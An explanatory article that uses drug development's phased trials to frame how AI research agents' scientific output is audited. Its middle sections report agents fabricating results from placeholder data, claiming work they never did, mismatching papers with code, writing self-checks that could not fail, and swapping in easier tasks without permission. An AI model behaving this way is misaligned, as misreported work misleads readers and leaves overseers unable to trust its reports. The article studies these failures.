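# What drug development's staged testing teaches about checking AI-generated science

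## What must be shown before a new medicine is believed to work?

Staged testing is a way to decide whether a claim deserves trust by putting it through a sequence of tests, each usually larger and more expensive than the last. Failing any one of them can end the process. Drug development is a well-documented example. A company tests a promising compound in cells and animals, then in a few dozen people, then in hundreds and often thousands. Finally, it has to persuade a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most compounds that reach human testing fail.

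Science more widely now has a similar need for checking, because AI research agents produce plausible claims faster than people can check them. These agents are AI systems that carry out several steps of research, such as planning, experiments, analysis and writing, with little supervision. For more than sixty years, drug developers have dealt with plausible claims that usually turn out wrong, and their successes and failures offer a comparison for checking AI-generated science.

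### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Imagine a compound for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. In cell cultures it blocks a molecule involved in inflammation, and in mice it reduces swelling. These results give a reason to try the compound in people and some idea of a safe starting dose, but they don't show whether it helps patients. The developer, called the sponsor, may drop the compound at this point for any reason, including money.

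A sponsor that wants to test a drug in people sends the FDA an application with its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and study plan, or protocol. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, an overview of clinical research, the agency has 30 days to review the application. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk or if the application contains too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the trial.

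In Phase 1, researchers study how the body absorbs and breaks down the compound and which side effects appear as the dose rises. The subjects are often healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs are tested in patients from the start. In Phase 2, researchers give the compound to people with arthritis and look for signs that it works. The outcome a trial measures to decide whether a treatment works is called an endpoint. In Phase 2, the endpoint may be a marker of inflammation in the blood instead of pain or disability. A measure like this, used in place of the outcome patients care about, is called a surrogate endpoint.

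Phase 2 trials are usually too small to establish whether a drug benefits patients, and are mainly used to design Phase 3 trials. The preferred endpoint in Phase 3 is a clinical endpoint, which reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. For the arthritis compound, it could be the share of patients whose pain and joint function improve by an amount fixed in advance. Trials meant to supply the main evidence for approval are called pivotal trials.

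The numbers of subjects for Phases 1 to 3 in the table below come from eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the current US regulation. The phases generally happen in order but may overlap.

| Stage | Question | Usual number of subjects | Typical endpoint | Who can stop the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and animal studies | Does the compound act on the disease process, and is it safe enough to try in people? | No human subjects | Biological effect, toxicity | Sponsor; FDA, by blocking the first human trial |
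| Phase 1 | How does the body handle it, and what dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 80 | Blood levels, side effects | Sponsor; FDA; ethics committee |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | Surrogate or early clinical measure, common side effects | Sponsor; FDA; ethics committee |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Several hundred to several thousand | Symptoms, function or survival; side effects | Sponsor, often on the advice of a data monitoring board; FDA; ethics committee |
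| Regulatory review | Does the evidence meet the legal standard? | Usually no new subjects | All trial results together | FDA, by refusing approval; sponsor, by withdrawing the application |
| Monitoring after approval (Phase 4) | Do rare or late harms appear? | Several thousand in formal studies, plus patients in ordinary care | Side effects, long-term outcomes | FDA, by withdrawing approval; sponsor, by ending sales |

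The last row is included because even Phase 3 trials involve far fewer people than will take the drug in ordinary use. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a three-in-four chance that no case will occur in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people.

Each stage addresses a different uncertainty, and a test that is essential for one drug may add little for another. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a developer of biological drugs, make this point in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, an August 2026 essay from the Petrie-Flom Center. They write that a patient trial may add little after laboratory comparison of a near copy with an approved biological medicine, but that a high-confidence prediction from a model cannot replace a trial for the first drug aimed at an unproven Alzheimer's mechanism. They want regulators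 to name the uncertainty that each major requirement is meant to resolve.

### Why Congress asked for controlled trials

Before 1962, US manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Much of the reform that changed this came from hearings held by Senator Estes Kefauver, and the FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's history, says it passed because of a narrowly averted disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns outside the United States. The FDA never approved it. Global Health NOW recounts that FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had pressed for more data, and that the company withdrew its application after the birth defects came to light in late 1961.

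Safety and effectiveness are hard to separate, so it makes sense that a safety disaster led to a law about effectiveness. All drugs have side effects, so calling one safe means weighing its harms against its benefits, and a drug that does nothing has no benefits to outweigh its harms.

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the government to refuse any new drug without "substantial evidence" that it would have the effect claimed on its label. The statute defines such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", carried out by qualified experts. The burden of proof is on the applicant, so the FDA can refuse a drug for lack of evidence without showing that it is useless. The same law allowed the government to demand animal tests before human trials, let officials copy and verify a manufacturer's records, and provided for withdrawing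 approval if later evidence counted against the drug or the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

The law left regulations to define a well-controlled study. *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists three things that observers can mistake for a drug effect: spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. All three can occur in an arthritis trial. Symptoms come and go, and people tend to join a trial when theirs are bad, so many would improve anyway. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report less pain, and a doctor who believes in it may count fewer swollen joints. Improvement in a hundred patients is therefore weak evidence without a comparison group. Under the regulation, uncontrolled studies cannot be the sole basis for approval, and isolated case reports do not count.

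A control group shows what would have happened without the drug. Its members may receive a placebo, another dose, no treatment or an established medicine. If the new drug and the established one do equally well, both may have worked or neither may have. Researchers normally compare against past patients only in special cases, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality, or general anaesthetics, whose effect is obvious.

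Randomisation assigns patients to groups by chance, so neither doctors nor patients can steer healthier people towards the new drug. Blinding hides the assignment from patients, from those who assess them, or from both. Blinding can fail, however. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients walk in six minutes, where the drug's noticeable effects reveal who is taking it. Knowing the assignment can influence the result. In the agency's view, such a flaw can disqualify a trial even if it was designed to be randomised and blinded.

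### One trial in numbers

Suppose the arthritis trial has 200 patients, 100 on the drug and 100 on placebo, and 40% of patients normally improve on placebo. If the drug does nothing, about 40 people should improve in each group, though the two numbers will rarely be equal, because of chance. Under a standard statistical test, a gap of 14 patients or more counts as evidence of an effect. With a useless drug, a gap that large in the drug's favour occurs in about 2.5% of trials. This percentage is the false positive rate, the probability that a false claim passes the test. The FDA draft describes 2.5% as the common level (statisticians often write it as 5%, counting gaps in both directions).

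If the drug does work and raises the share who improve to 60%, the gap will average 20 patients and will reach 14 in slightly more than 80% of such trials. That percentage is the trial's power, the probability that a true claim passes the test. With only 50 patients in each group, the gap would have to be at least 10 patients, or 20 percentage points, and the power would fall to just over 50%.

The probability that a drug works once its trial has succeeded depends on the trial's power and false positive rate, and also on what fraction of the drugs entering such trials work. Imagine 1,000 drugs, each tested with 80% power and a 2.5% false positive rate. If 100 of them work, 80 of those will pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so roughly a fifth of the successes are false. If only 10 work, the same trials will pass 8 of them, along with about 25 useless ones, so about three quarters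 of the successes are false.

A second, independent trial would cut those 25 false successes to fewer than one, but it would also lose one or two of the 8 good drugs. This is a strong argument for repetition, and two pivotal trials were long the FDA's default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a move to one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA draft warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when there was little prior reason to expect success. It also notes that two identical trials can share a hidden flaw, so two different ones may be more persuasive.

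This arithmetic assumes that the sponsor chose the endpoint and the analysis before seeing the results. A sponsor who measures twenty unrelated outcomes and reports the best has about a 40% chance of finding a "success" for a useless drug. Regulators therefore expect a written analysis plan in advance.

### Who runs the trial, and who can look inside it

The sponsor starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. Investigators, usually doctors at hospitals and clinics, treat the patients and record what happens to them. An ethics committee reviews the protocol and protects the participants. In many large trials, a data monitoring board follows the results as they come in. The regulator judges the completed file.

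Much of this division of work concerns access to data. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of an international standard, says that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data captured during a trial, because it could then change the data without detection. The sponsor also should not alter an investigator's entries unless the change is justified, documented and agreed with the investigator beforehand. It must restrict editing before the final analysis, and must justify and report any change made after the treatment assignments become known. Auditors and inspectors can compare the trial data with the source records, such as a patient's hospital file.

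The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), also a draft guidance, notes that the monitoring board is often the only group that sees results by treatment arm while a trial is running. The board may recommend stopping because the drug appears harmful, the benefit is already clear, or the trial has little chance of succeeding. Boards usually require less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. Every extra look at the data is another chance for a lucky result, so the rules for stopping early on a positive finding must be fixed in advance. Members should have no financial stake in the outcome, and people with known strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable.

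The separation is far from complete. The sponsor designs the trial, selects the sites, usually helps appoint the monitoring board and submits the application. The board can only make recommendations, and US rules require a board only for certain emergency trials in which some patients are enrolled without their consent. Still, a sponsor that wanted to make its results look better would have to get past investigators who hold their own records and a regulator whose statisticians and medical officers examine the data.

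### What a research agent does

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that use a large language model to carry out at least one stage of research and that choose their own next action within it. The more ambitious systems join the stages into a single loop. The agent reads the literature, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for an experiment, and examines the output. It may revise and rerun the code many times before it drafts a manuscript. In some systems, a second AI model reviews the draft.

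The results are claims of quite different kinds. If a mathematical proof is written in a suitable formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step. Others can check a benchmark gain, meaning a better score on a standard test, by rerunning the code, though they also need to ask whether the method it beat was a weak one. A statistical association, such as one between a medicine and a lower rate of some disease in health records, is harder to check. Rerunning the analysis confirms the calculation but cannot show that the pattern holds in other people, or that the medicine is the cause. Testing a biological mechanism, such as the claim that blocking a certain protein slows arthritis, requires new laboratory experiments, and clinical trials if anyone wants to use it to treat patients. The arthritis compound started with a claim of this kind.

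In drug-trial terms, a research agent can be sponsor, investigator, statistician and author at once. It can decide which runs count, choose the analysis after seeing the output and then write the only account of what happened. Even without any intent to deceive, an agent that tries twenty variants and reports the best one runs the same risk of reporting a chance result as the sponsor with twenty endpoints. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent's manuscript can mislead through results picked afterwards from many attempts, weak comparisons, runs that nobody can reproduce and invented citations.

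The closest equivalent to a trial's source records is the execution log, which shows what an agent ran, in what order and with what output. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and centres on computing research, where such records should be easiest to share. An outsider with only the code can often repeat the final analysis, but can't tell how many attempts came before it.

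## What do AI research agents get wrong when their work is audited?

An auditor who has an agent's code and execution logs can compare its paper with what it ran. In recent audits, the most common fault is that the paper describes somewhat different work from what the agent did. Some agents have also invented results, though it is hard to tell how often. Other faults are in the research itself, so accurate reporting would not fix them. Agents test ideas on too little data, give up on hard objectives early, and accept their own work after weak checks.

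### Made-up results in 2025

An early audit found that an AI agent fabricated experimental results. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 machine-learning research tasks from conference workshops and built an agent that goes from an idea to a finished paper. They tested the experimental stage on ten tasks, using Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. Typically, the code had crashed or a software component was missing, and the agent generated plausible numbers instead. It did so even when instructed not to fabricate results.

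The writing gave little sign that the research was unsound. On a ten-point scale, AI judges gave the complete papers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 7.75 for clarity and 4.05 for soundness. Human reviewers caught some fabrication because the numbers were implausible. One noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have been near 0.5. The AI judges, which could also read the code and logs, found more cases of fabrication.

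Ten tasks are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the model is now old. In more recent audits, agents can run long experiments but often report them wrongly.

### Fifteen open problems, 135 papers

The largest of these audits is a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most with current or past posts at US Department of Energy laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and each would merit publication if done well. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some require a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. All the experiments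 run on a computer, so the results don't extend to claims that need laboratory tests, such as those in biology.

There is no answer key for an open problem. Instead, the scientists set out what a successful paper would have to do, an AI model drafted their criteria into detailed checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits. A paper had to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper matches the code and logs, with no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
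- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied every file and record that the task requires.
- **Sufficiency:** the work reaches the scientific standard that the scientist set.

The agents knew all the requirements in advance. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. If an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds.

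Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all three conditions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity condition, only one was complete, and none was sufficient.

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. The table shows how the faults were distributed. Each figure is out of 15 papers, except in the last row and the last column.

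| Agent | Passed on integrity | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict the record | False claims of completed work | Average share of integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 65% |
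| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 57% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 54% |
| All nine (135 papers) | 21 | 90 | 85 | 68 | |

Failure rates vary so widely between agents that a single rate for "AI research agents" would mean little. Running time doesn't explain the differences. The slowest agents were among the weakest, but any given agent's longer runs were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than its shorter ones.

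Two other faults have close parallels in drug trials. In 23 papers, the agent used data set aside for the final test while still developing its method, which is like looking at a trial's results before choosing the analysis. In 128 papers, the required files or records were inadequate. The required records included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, much like the analysis plan that regulators expect from a sponsor.

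### Checks that could not fail

Lee and colleagues inspected the work records of 64 submissions to find out why the papers fell short. In 58, they found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently, either by treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement or by accepting a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the assigned work with something smaller or easier without permission.

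In one case from Claude Fable 5, a check passed even though planned work was missing. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. The program that launched the experiments included these families only at setting 7, so four planned runs were never scheduled. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished, but this checker took its list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the original plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete and no missing outputs, when the correct figure was 41 of 45. The agent kept trusting the checker in later reviews.

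The checker worked as written, and running it again would have given the same answer. A clinic would make the same mistake if it measured trial attendance against its appointment diary, because patients nobody had booked would never count as missing. An auditor can find the error only by comparing the work with a list that existed before the work began.

Claude Opus 4.8 made a simpler mistake when it declared a table of molecular features complete, although the table listed 17 features and its paper described 27. It then searched the paper for formatting errors, placeholder text and outdated phrases, and reported that every check had passed. It discovered the mismatch more than 500 steps after first declaring the table complete.

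The records of missed requirements are harder to judge. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one division of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. The method also missed its target for learning from less data and did worse on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged all this and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure, since the agent had no time limit and could have tried another approach. In drug development, though, a sponsor should report a missed endpoint rather than keep changing the analysis until it succeeds. The agent could legitimately have made more attempts, because its task was to develop a method, but only if the paper disclosed them.

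The figure of 58 out of 64 probably covers only seven of the nine agents. Lee and colleagues describe the 64 records as a random sample of 105 submissions from all nine, but the nine agents produced 135 papers, and the list of inspected records omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Seven agents with 15 papers each would give 105, so this part of the study probably predates the addition of those two. A passage on running time probably does too, because it calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent with papers that passed on integrity, which the main results contradict.

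The inspection therefore seems to leave out two of the three best agents. Among the seven it covered, lenient self-checking appeared in six of the 12 sampled records from GPT-5.6 Sol and in all 52 records from the other six agents. An AI model first flagged possible examples of the three behaviours, and three authors then checked its verdicts.

### How much does the grading explain?

A paper failed on integrity if it missed any item on its checklist, and checklists averaged about 18 items. An agent that met each item with 95% probability, independently of the others, would pass all 18 only about 40% of the time. Some of the misses were also small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the judge's explanations and found papers that failed for reporting 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, or ten repeat runs where the agent had done nine. It would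 be harsh to call a whole paper dishonest because of one such error.

The strict pass mark affects the better agents most. When Lee and colleagues lowered it to 90% of the items, which allows about one miss, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 4 integrity passes to 9, and GPT-6 Astra from 11 to 13. The bottom six agents still had none. They missed between a third and almost half of their items on average, so the strict rule doesn't explain their failure. Four of GPT-6 Astra's papers also reached 90% of the scientists' standard for sufficiency. The figure "none of 135" is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a paper that is wrong throughout.

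The choice of judge is a more serious weakness. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and came out best, whereas a drug regulator wouldn't let a sponsor assess its own application. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts, and it agreed with all 41 expert criticisms about whether a paper had met the scientist's goal. But those papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison couldn't show whether GPT-6 Astra was lenient towards its own work. The experts were asked about goals, weaknesses and quality, so the agreement supports the sufficiency grades better than the integrity grades. Agreement was weaker on scientific quality and impact, where the checklists covered about three quarters of the experts' criticisms and the judge agreed with 64% of those.

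Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity with the same instructions and checklists. Like the original OpenAI judge, it found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's two agents, even though it is made by a competitor, Anthropic. This suggests that the OpenAI agents' lead isn't just due to bias in the original judge. However, Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers, while the original judge had passed 6. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though with so few papers that could be chance. The order of the groups is therefore better supported than the pass rates.

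There is also no human baseline, because Lee and colleagues did not grade scientists' papers against the same checklists. Human papers contain errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used software to recalculate the statistics reported in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That test is much narrower than an 18-item comparison with code and logs, which few human papers have undergone.

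### Invented numbers or misplaced ones?

An unsupported number in an agent's paper may be made up, or it may be a real result attached to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate the two by taking 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark's papers and searching the agents' files for the source of each. After setting aside 45 that were not results, they traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 did not appear at all. After adjusting for how the team drew the sample, 81% of unsupported numbers belonged to something else.

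Some of the mix-ups would change a paper's conclusions. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the figure came from the baseline the method was meant to beat. Others reported a standard deviation as an error rate, or the result of one run as the average of several. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is careless attribution, not invention. The judge's records support this, since items comparing the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, while items checking for hard-coded results (values typed into a program and presented as computed) failed 1% of the time.

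The evidence that agents misplace numbers rather than invent them is weaker than the 81% suggests, because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, and many match a given value by chance. The same team changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, then searched the files for the altered values. Nearly nine in ten matched something, and about seven in ten did even when the search left out bulk data. An invented number would therefore usually look like a misplaced one. In one example, a paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. That match could easily be a coincidence, but chance is a much less likely explanation when a baseline's result appears under the new method's name. Misplacement certainly happens, but 81% is closer to an upper limit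 than to an estimate.

The study also covers only numbers, so it does not show how many of the 68 papers with false claims of completed work contained other invented material, such as a description of an experiment that never took place.

Preventing mixed-up results takes different safeguards from preventing made-up ones. An agent that copies results into its paper can be made to fill its tables directly from the result files, with each value labelled by run and measure. That would stop many mix-ups but would do little about an agent that makes up results. Both errors may do the same damage to a reader who relies on the paper, just as crediting a drug with the recovery of patients on placebo is as misleading as inventing patients.

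### Weak tests and ignored evidence

A paper can match its logs perfectly and still be poor research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the original authors to review the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, a clear advance on the crashes of 2025. The original authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

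The main problem was the agents' judgement. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic. They presented the negative results as findings, although tests that small have low power and so provide only weak evidence that an effect is absent. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

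Two papers are too few to show how common these faults are, and the reviewers, who had their own preferred answers, knew that an AI had written the papers. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults, so the faults were not specific to one model.

Kirgis and colleagues had experts judge finished papers, while *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps agents took to reach their results. The study covered more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight scientific areas. In one task, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes, with only a limited amount of sample. For some runs, the researchers labelled each step in the agent's written reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis,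 a test, a piece of evidence or a change of mind, and mapped how the steps connected.

In 68% of these records, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tried to test. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

These percentages describe the agents' written reasoning, not how often their answers were wrong. Agents ignored evidence most often on tasks with a well-defined procedure (82% of records), yet the best agents scored close to full marks on some of those tasks. Ignoring evidence did more harm when the agent had to work out what was going on. On the hardest version of the ion problem, even the best agent scored below 60%, and the chance that six separate attempts would all succeed was under 5%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B,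 all from 2024 or 2025, so current agents may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the records, although its labels agreed closely with human experts' labels on a sample of 25.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. This matters less when someone will test the results. A chemist may choose a compound for a bad reason, and a well-run trial can still show that it works, because the trial provides its own evidence. Poor reasoning then wastes time and money on candidates that fail. It is more dangerous when nobody plans a further test and readers have only the agent's paper to go on.

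## Where do drug candidates fail, and why do more candidates not fix it?

Only about 7% to 14% of drug candidates that enter human trials become approved medicines, depending on the method of counting. Drug companies have spent decades making and screening far more compounds, but the success rate has not risen. More candidates help only if early tests can pick out the good ones, which they often can't in drug development.

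### Success rates by phase

Citeline, a company that sells data on drug trials, tracks what share of programmes moves from each phase to the next. A programme is one drug tested against one disease, so a drug tested against three diseases counts as three. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports the rates for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. The table applies these rates to 1,000 programmes entering Phase 1.

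| Stage | Success rate | Programmes that pass | Programmes that stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 | 527 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 | 341 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 | 59 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 | 6 |

Multiplying the four rates (0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918) gives an overall success rate of 6.7%, or about one programme in fifteen. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, but more programmes stop in Phase 1 because all of them go through it.

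The Phase 1 success rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies now often enrolling patients in Phase 1 to look for early signs that a drug works, so they can drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials. Success rates in Phases 2 and 3 also fell, though by less, whereas earlier screening alone should have raised them. Part of the decline may come from a shift towards cancer drugs, which make up a growing share of programmes. Only 4.7% of them reach approval, compared with 19.1% of drugs for blood diseases.

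### Why other estimates are higher

Estimated success rates also depend on how researchers handle gaps in the records. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, got both 6.9% and 13.8% from the same set of industry trials. The lower figure comes from the usual method, which calculates a success rate for each phase from the recorded transitions and multiplies those rates together. They got the higher figure by following each programme from start to finish. If a programme had a Phase 1 and a Phase 3 trial on record but no Phase 2, they assumed it had passed Phase 2.

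Missing records can halve the estimated success rate. Suppose 100 programmes enter Phase 1, 40 reach Phase 2, 20 reach Phase 3 and 10 win approval, so the true rate is 10%. If the database is missing the Phase 2 records of 10 of the 20 programmes that reached Phase 3, only 30 programmes appear to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 (30%), and only 10 of those 30 appear to move on to Phase 3 (33%). The Phase 3 approval rate is still 10 out of 20 (50%). Multiplying the three rates gives 5%. Following whole programmes gives the correct 10%, because it compares approvals with the programmes that started.

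That method can miss failed programmes, because companies tend to publicise successes and some failures may never have entered the database. Wong and colleagues drew on several kinds of source to reduce this bias, but some may remain.

Success rates can also be calculated per drug instead of per programme. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022, and 274 first approvals, an overall rate of 13.1%. Their headline figure of 14.3% is the average of the companies' separate rates, which ranged from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. A drug that fails in three diseases and succeeds in a fourth counts as one success out of one here, but as one out of four in Citeline's data. The count is approximate because some drugs were already in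 trials in 2006 and others were still in trials in 2022.

At least six in seven candidates fail by any of these industry-wide counts. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates were the same in 2025 as in 2024.

### Six decades of failure, and a dispute about animals

Drug candidates fail about as often now as they did in the 1960s. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 estimates of the failure rate from 25 publications covering 1963 to 2017. The average was about 90% in the 1960s, fell to about 80% in the 1970s and 1980s, and rose to 91% in the 2000s and 2010s. These averages are rough because they give a survey of 58 compounds the same weight as a database of more than 21,000, and many of the datasets overlap. The lower rates for the 1970s and 1980s come mostly from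 small surveys of companies, so that dip is less reliable than the finding of no long-term improvement.

Filipova and colleagues also collected the reported reasons for failure. On average, 77% were biological, mainly that the drug didn't work or wasn't safe, and the rest were commercial, strategic or undisclosed. Since companies normally check efficacy and safety in animals before human trials, the team concluded that animal testing predicts human results poorly. They recommend "new approach methodologies" (the NAMs of the title), such as computer models and human tissue grown on chips. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for organisations that campaign against animal experiments or for companies that develop the alternatives.

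*Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) replies to a critical letter to the journal from Groenen. By its account, Groenen argued that the 77% figure shows where drugs fail, but not why. A drug may fail to help patients because its developer chose the wrong target, disease, dose or patients, which would not be a failure of the animal model. Failure rates could also stay high for economic reasons, since companies abandon doubtful programmes early, regulators demand more, and the remaining diseases are harder to treat.

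In their reply, Filipova and colleagues say that they only described the reported causes and never called animal models the root cause. They add that Groenen has no evidence that bad decisions by developers explain most efficacy failures. Their original paper went further, calling poor translation from preclinical tests, which rely heavily on animals, the more likely explanation for persistently high failure rates. Groenen's objection to that conclusion is sound. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review that favours non-animal methods, makes a similar concession, but notes that drugs that fail for lack of efficacy had usually seemed to work in an animal.

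The data leave out every compound that companies dropped after animal tests, so they can't show how many bad drugs those tests stopped. If good candidates are rare, most of those that pass even a good test can be bad.

Direct comparisons of animal and human results are more informative. In one industry dataset that the reply cites, animal studies detected only 48% of the toxic effects seen in people, but when they showed no toxicity, people showed none either 86% of the time. Animal studies are therefore useful, though far from reliable, for predicting safety, but most late failures are about efficacy.

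### Why Phase 2 is the hardest step

A compound that has no effect on the disease can pass a traditional Phase 1 trial, as long as people tolerate it and it behaves as expected in the body. Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether it treats the disease. For the arthritis compound to succeed there, the molecule it blocks must matter in human arthritis, enough of the compound must reach the joints at a safe dose, the trial must include patients whose disease depends on that molecule, and the endpoint must be able to show the benefit. If each of these had a 75% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true only 32% of the time. The 75% is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows how assumptions that are each likely to be true can together give a success rate close to the one in Citeline's data.

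Studies of why drugs fail support this account. In a 2016 study cited by Filipova and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues attributed 57% of late-stage failures to lack of efficacy, 17% to safety and 22% to commercial reasons. *From vivarium to NAM-centred laboratory* attributes 40–50% of failures to efficacy and about 30% to toxicity. A commercial failure doesn't necessarily mean the claim about the drug was false, since a company may abandon a drug that works because a competitor has a better one.

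*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an industry analysis of 2006–2015 data in which Phase 2 was the hardest step in every disease area. Psychiatry had the lowest Phase 2 success rate, at 24%. Roland reports that drugs developed with AI at small companies do better than comparable drugs in Phase 1 but no better in Phase 2.

Many drugs that pass Phase 2 fail in Phase 3. Some passed on a surrogate endpoint that didn't reflect what patients care about. Others passed by luck, which also makes a drug that works look better than it is. In the arthritis trial with only 50 patients in each group, the drug's true effect is 20 percentage points, but a trial succeeds only if the observed gap is at least 20 points, so the average gap in successful trials is about 27 points. A sponsor who assumed the true effect was 27 points would calculate that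 another trial of the same size had 80% power, when its real power would still be only a little over 50%.

### What has improved the odds

One way to raise the success rate is to start with better targets, the molecules that drugs are meant to act on. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, a 2019 modelling study, estimates from the success rate how many candidates have the right target. It assumes that 10% of candidates succeed in human trials, and that the trials have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. If *x* is the share of candidates with the right target, then 0.80*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.10, so *x* is 6.7%, or one in fifteen.

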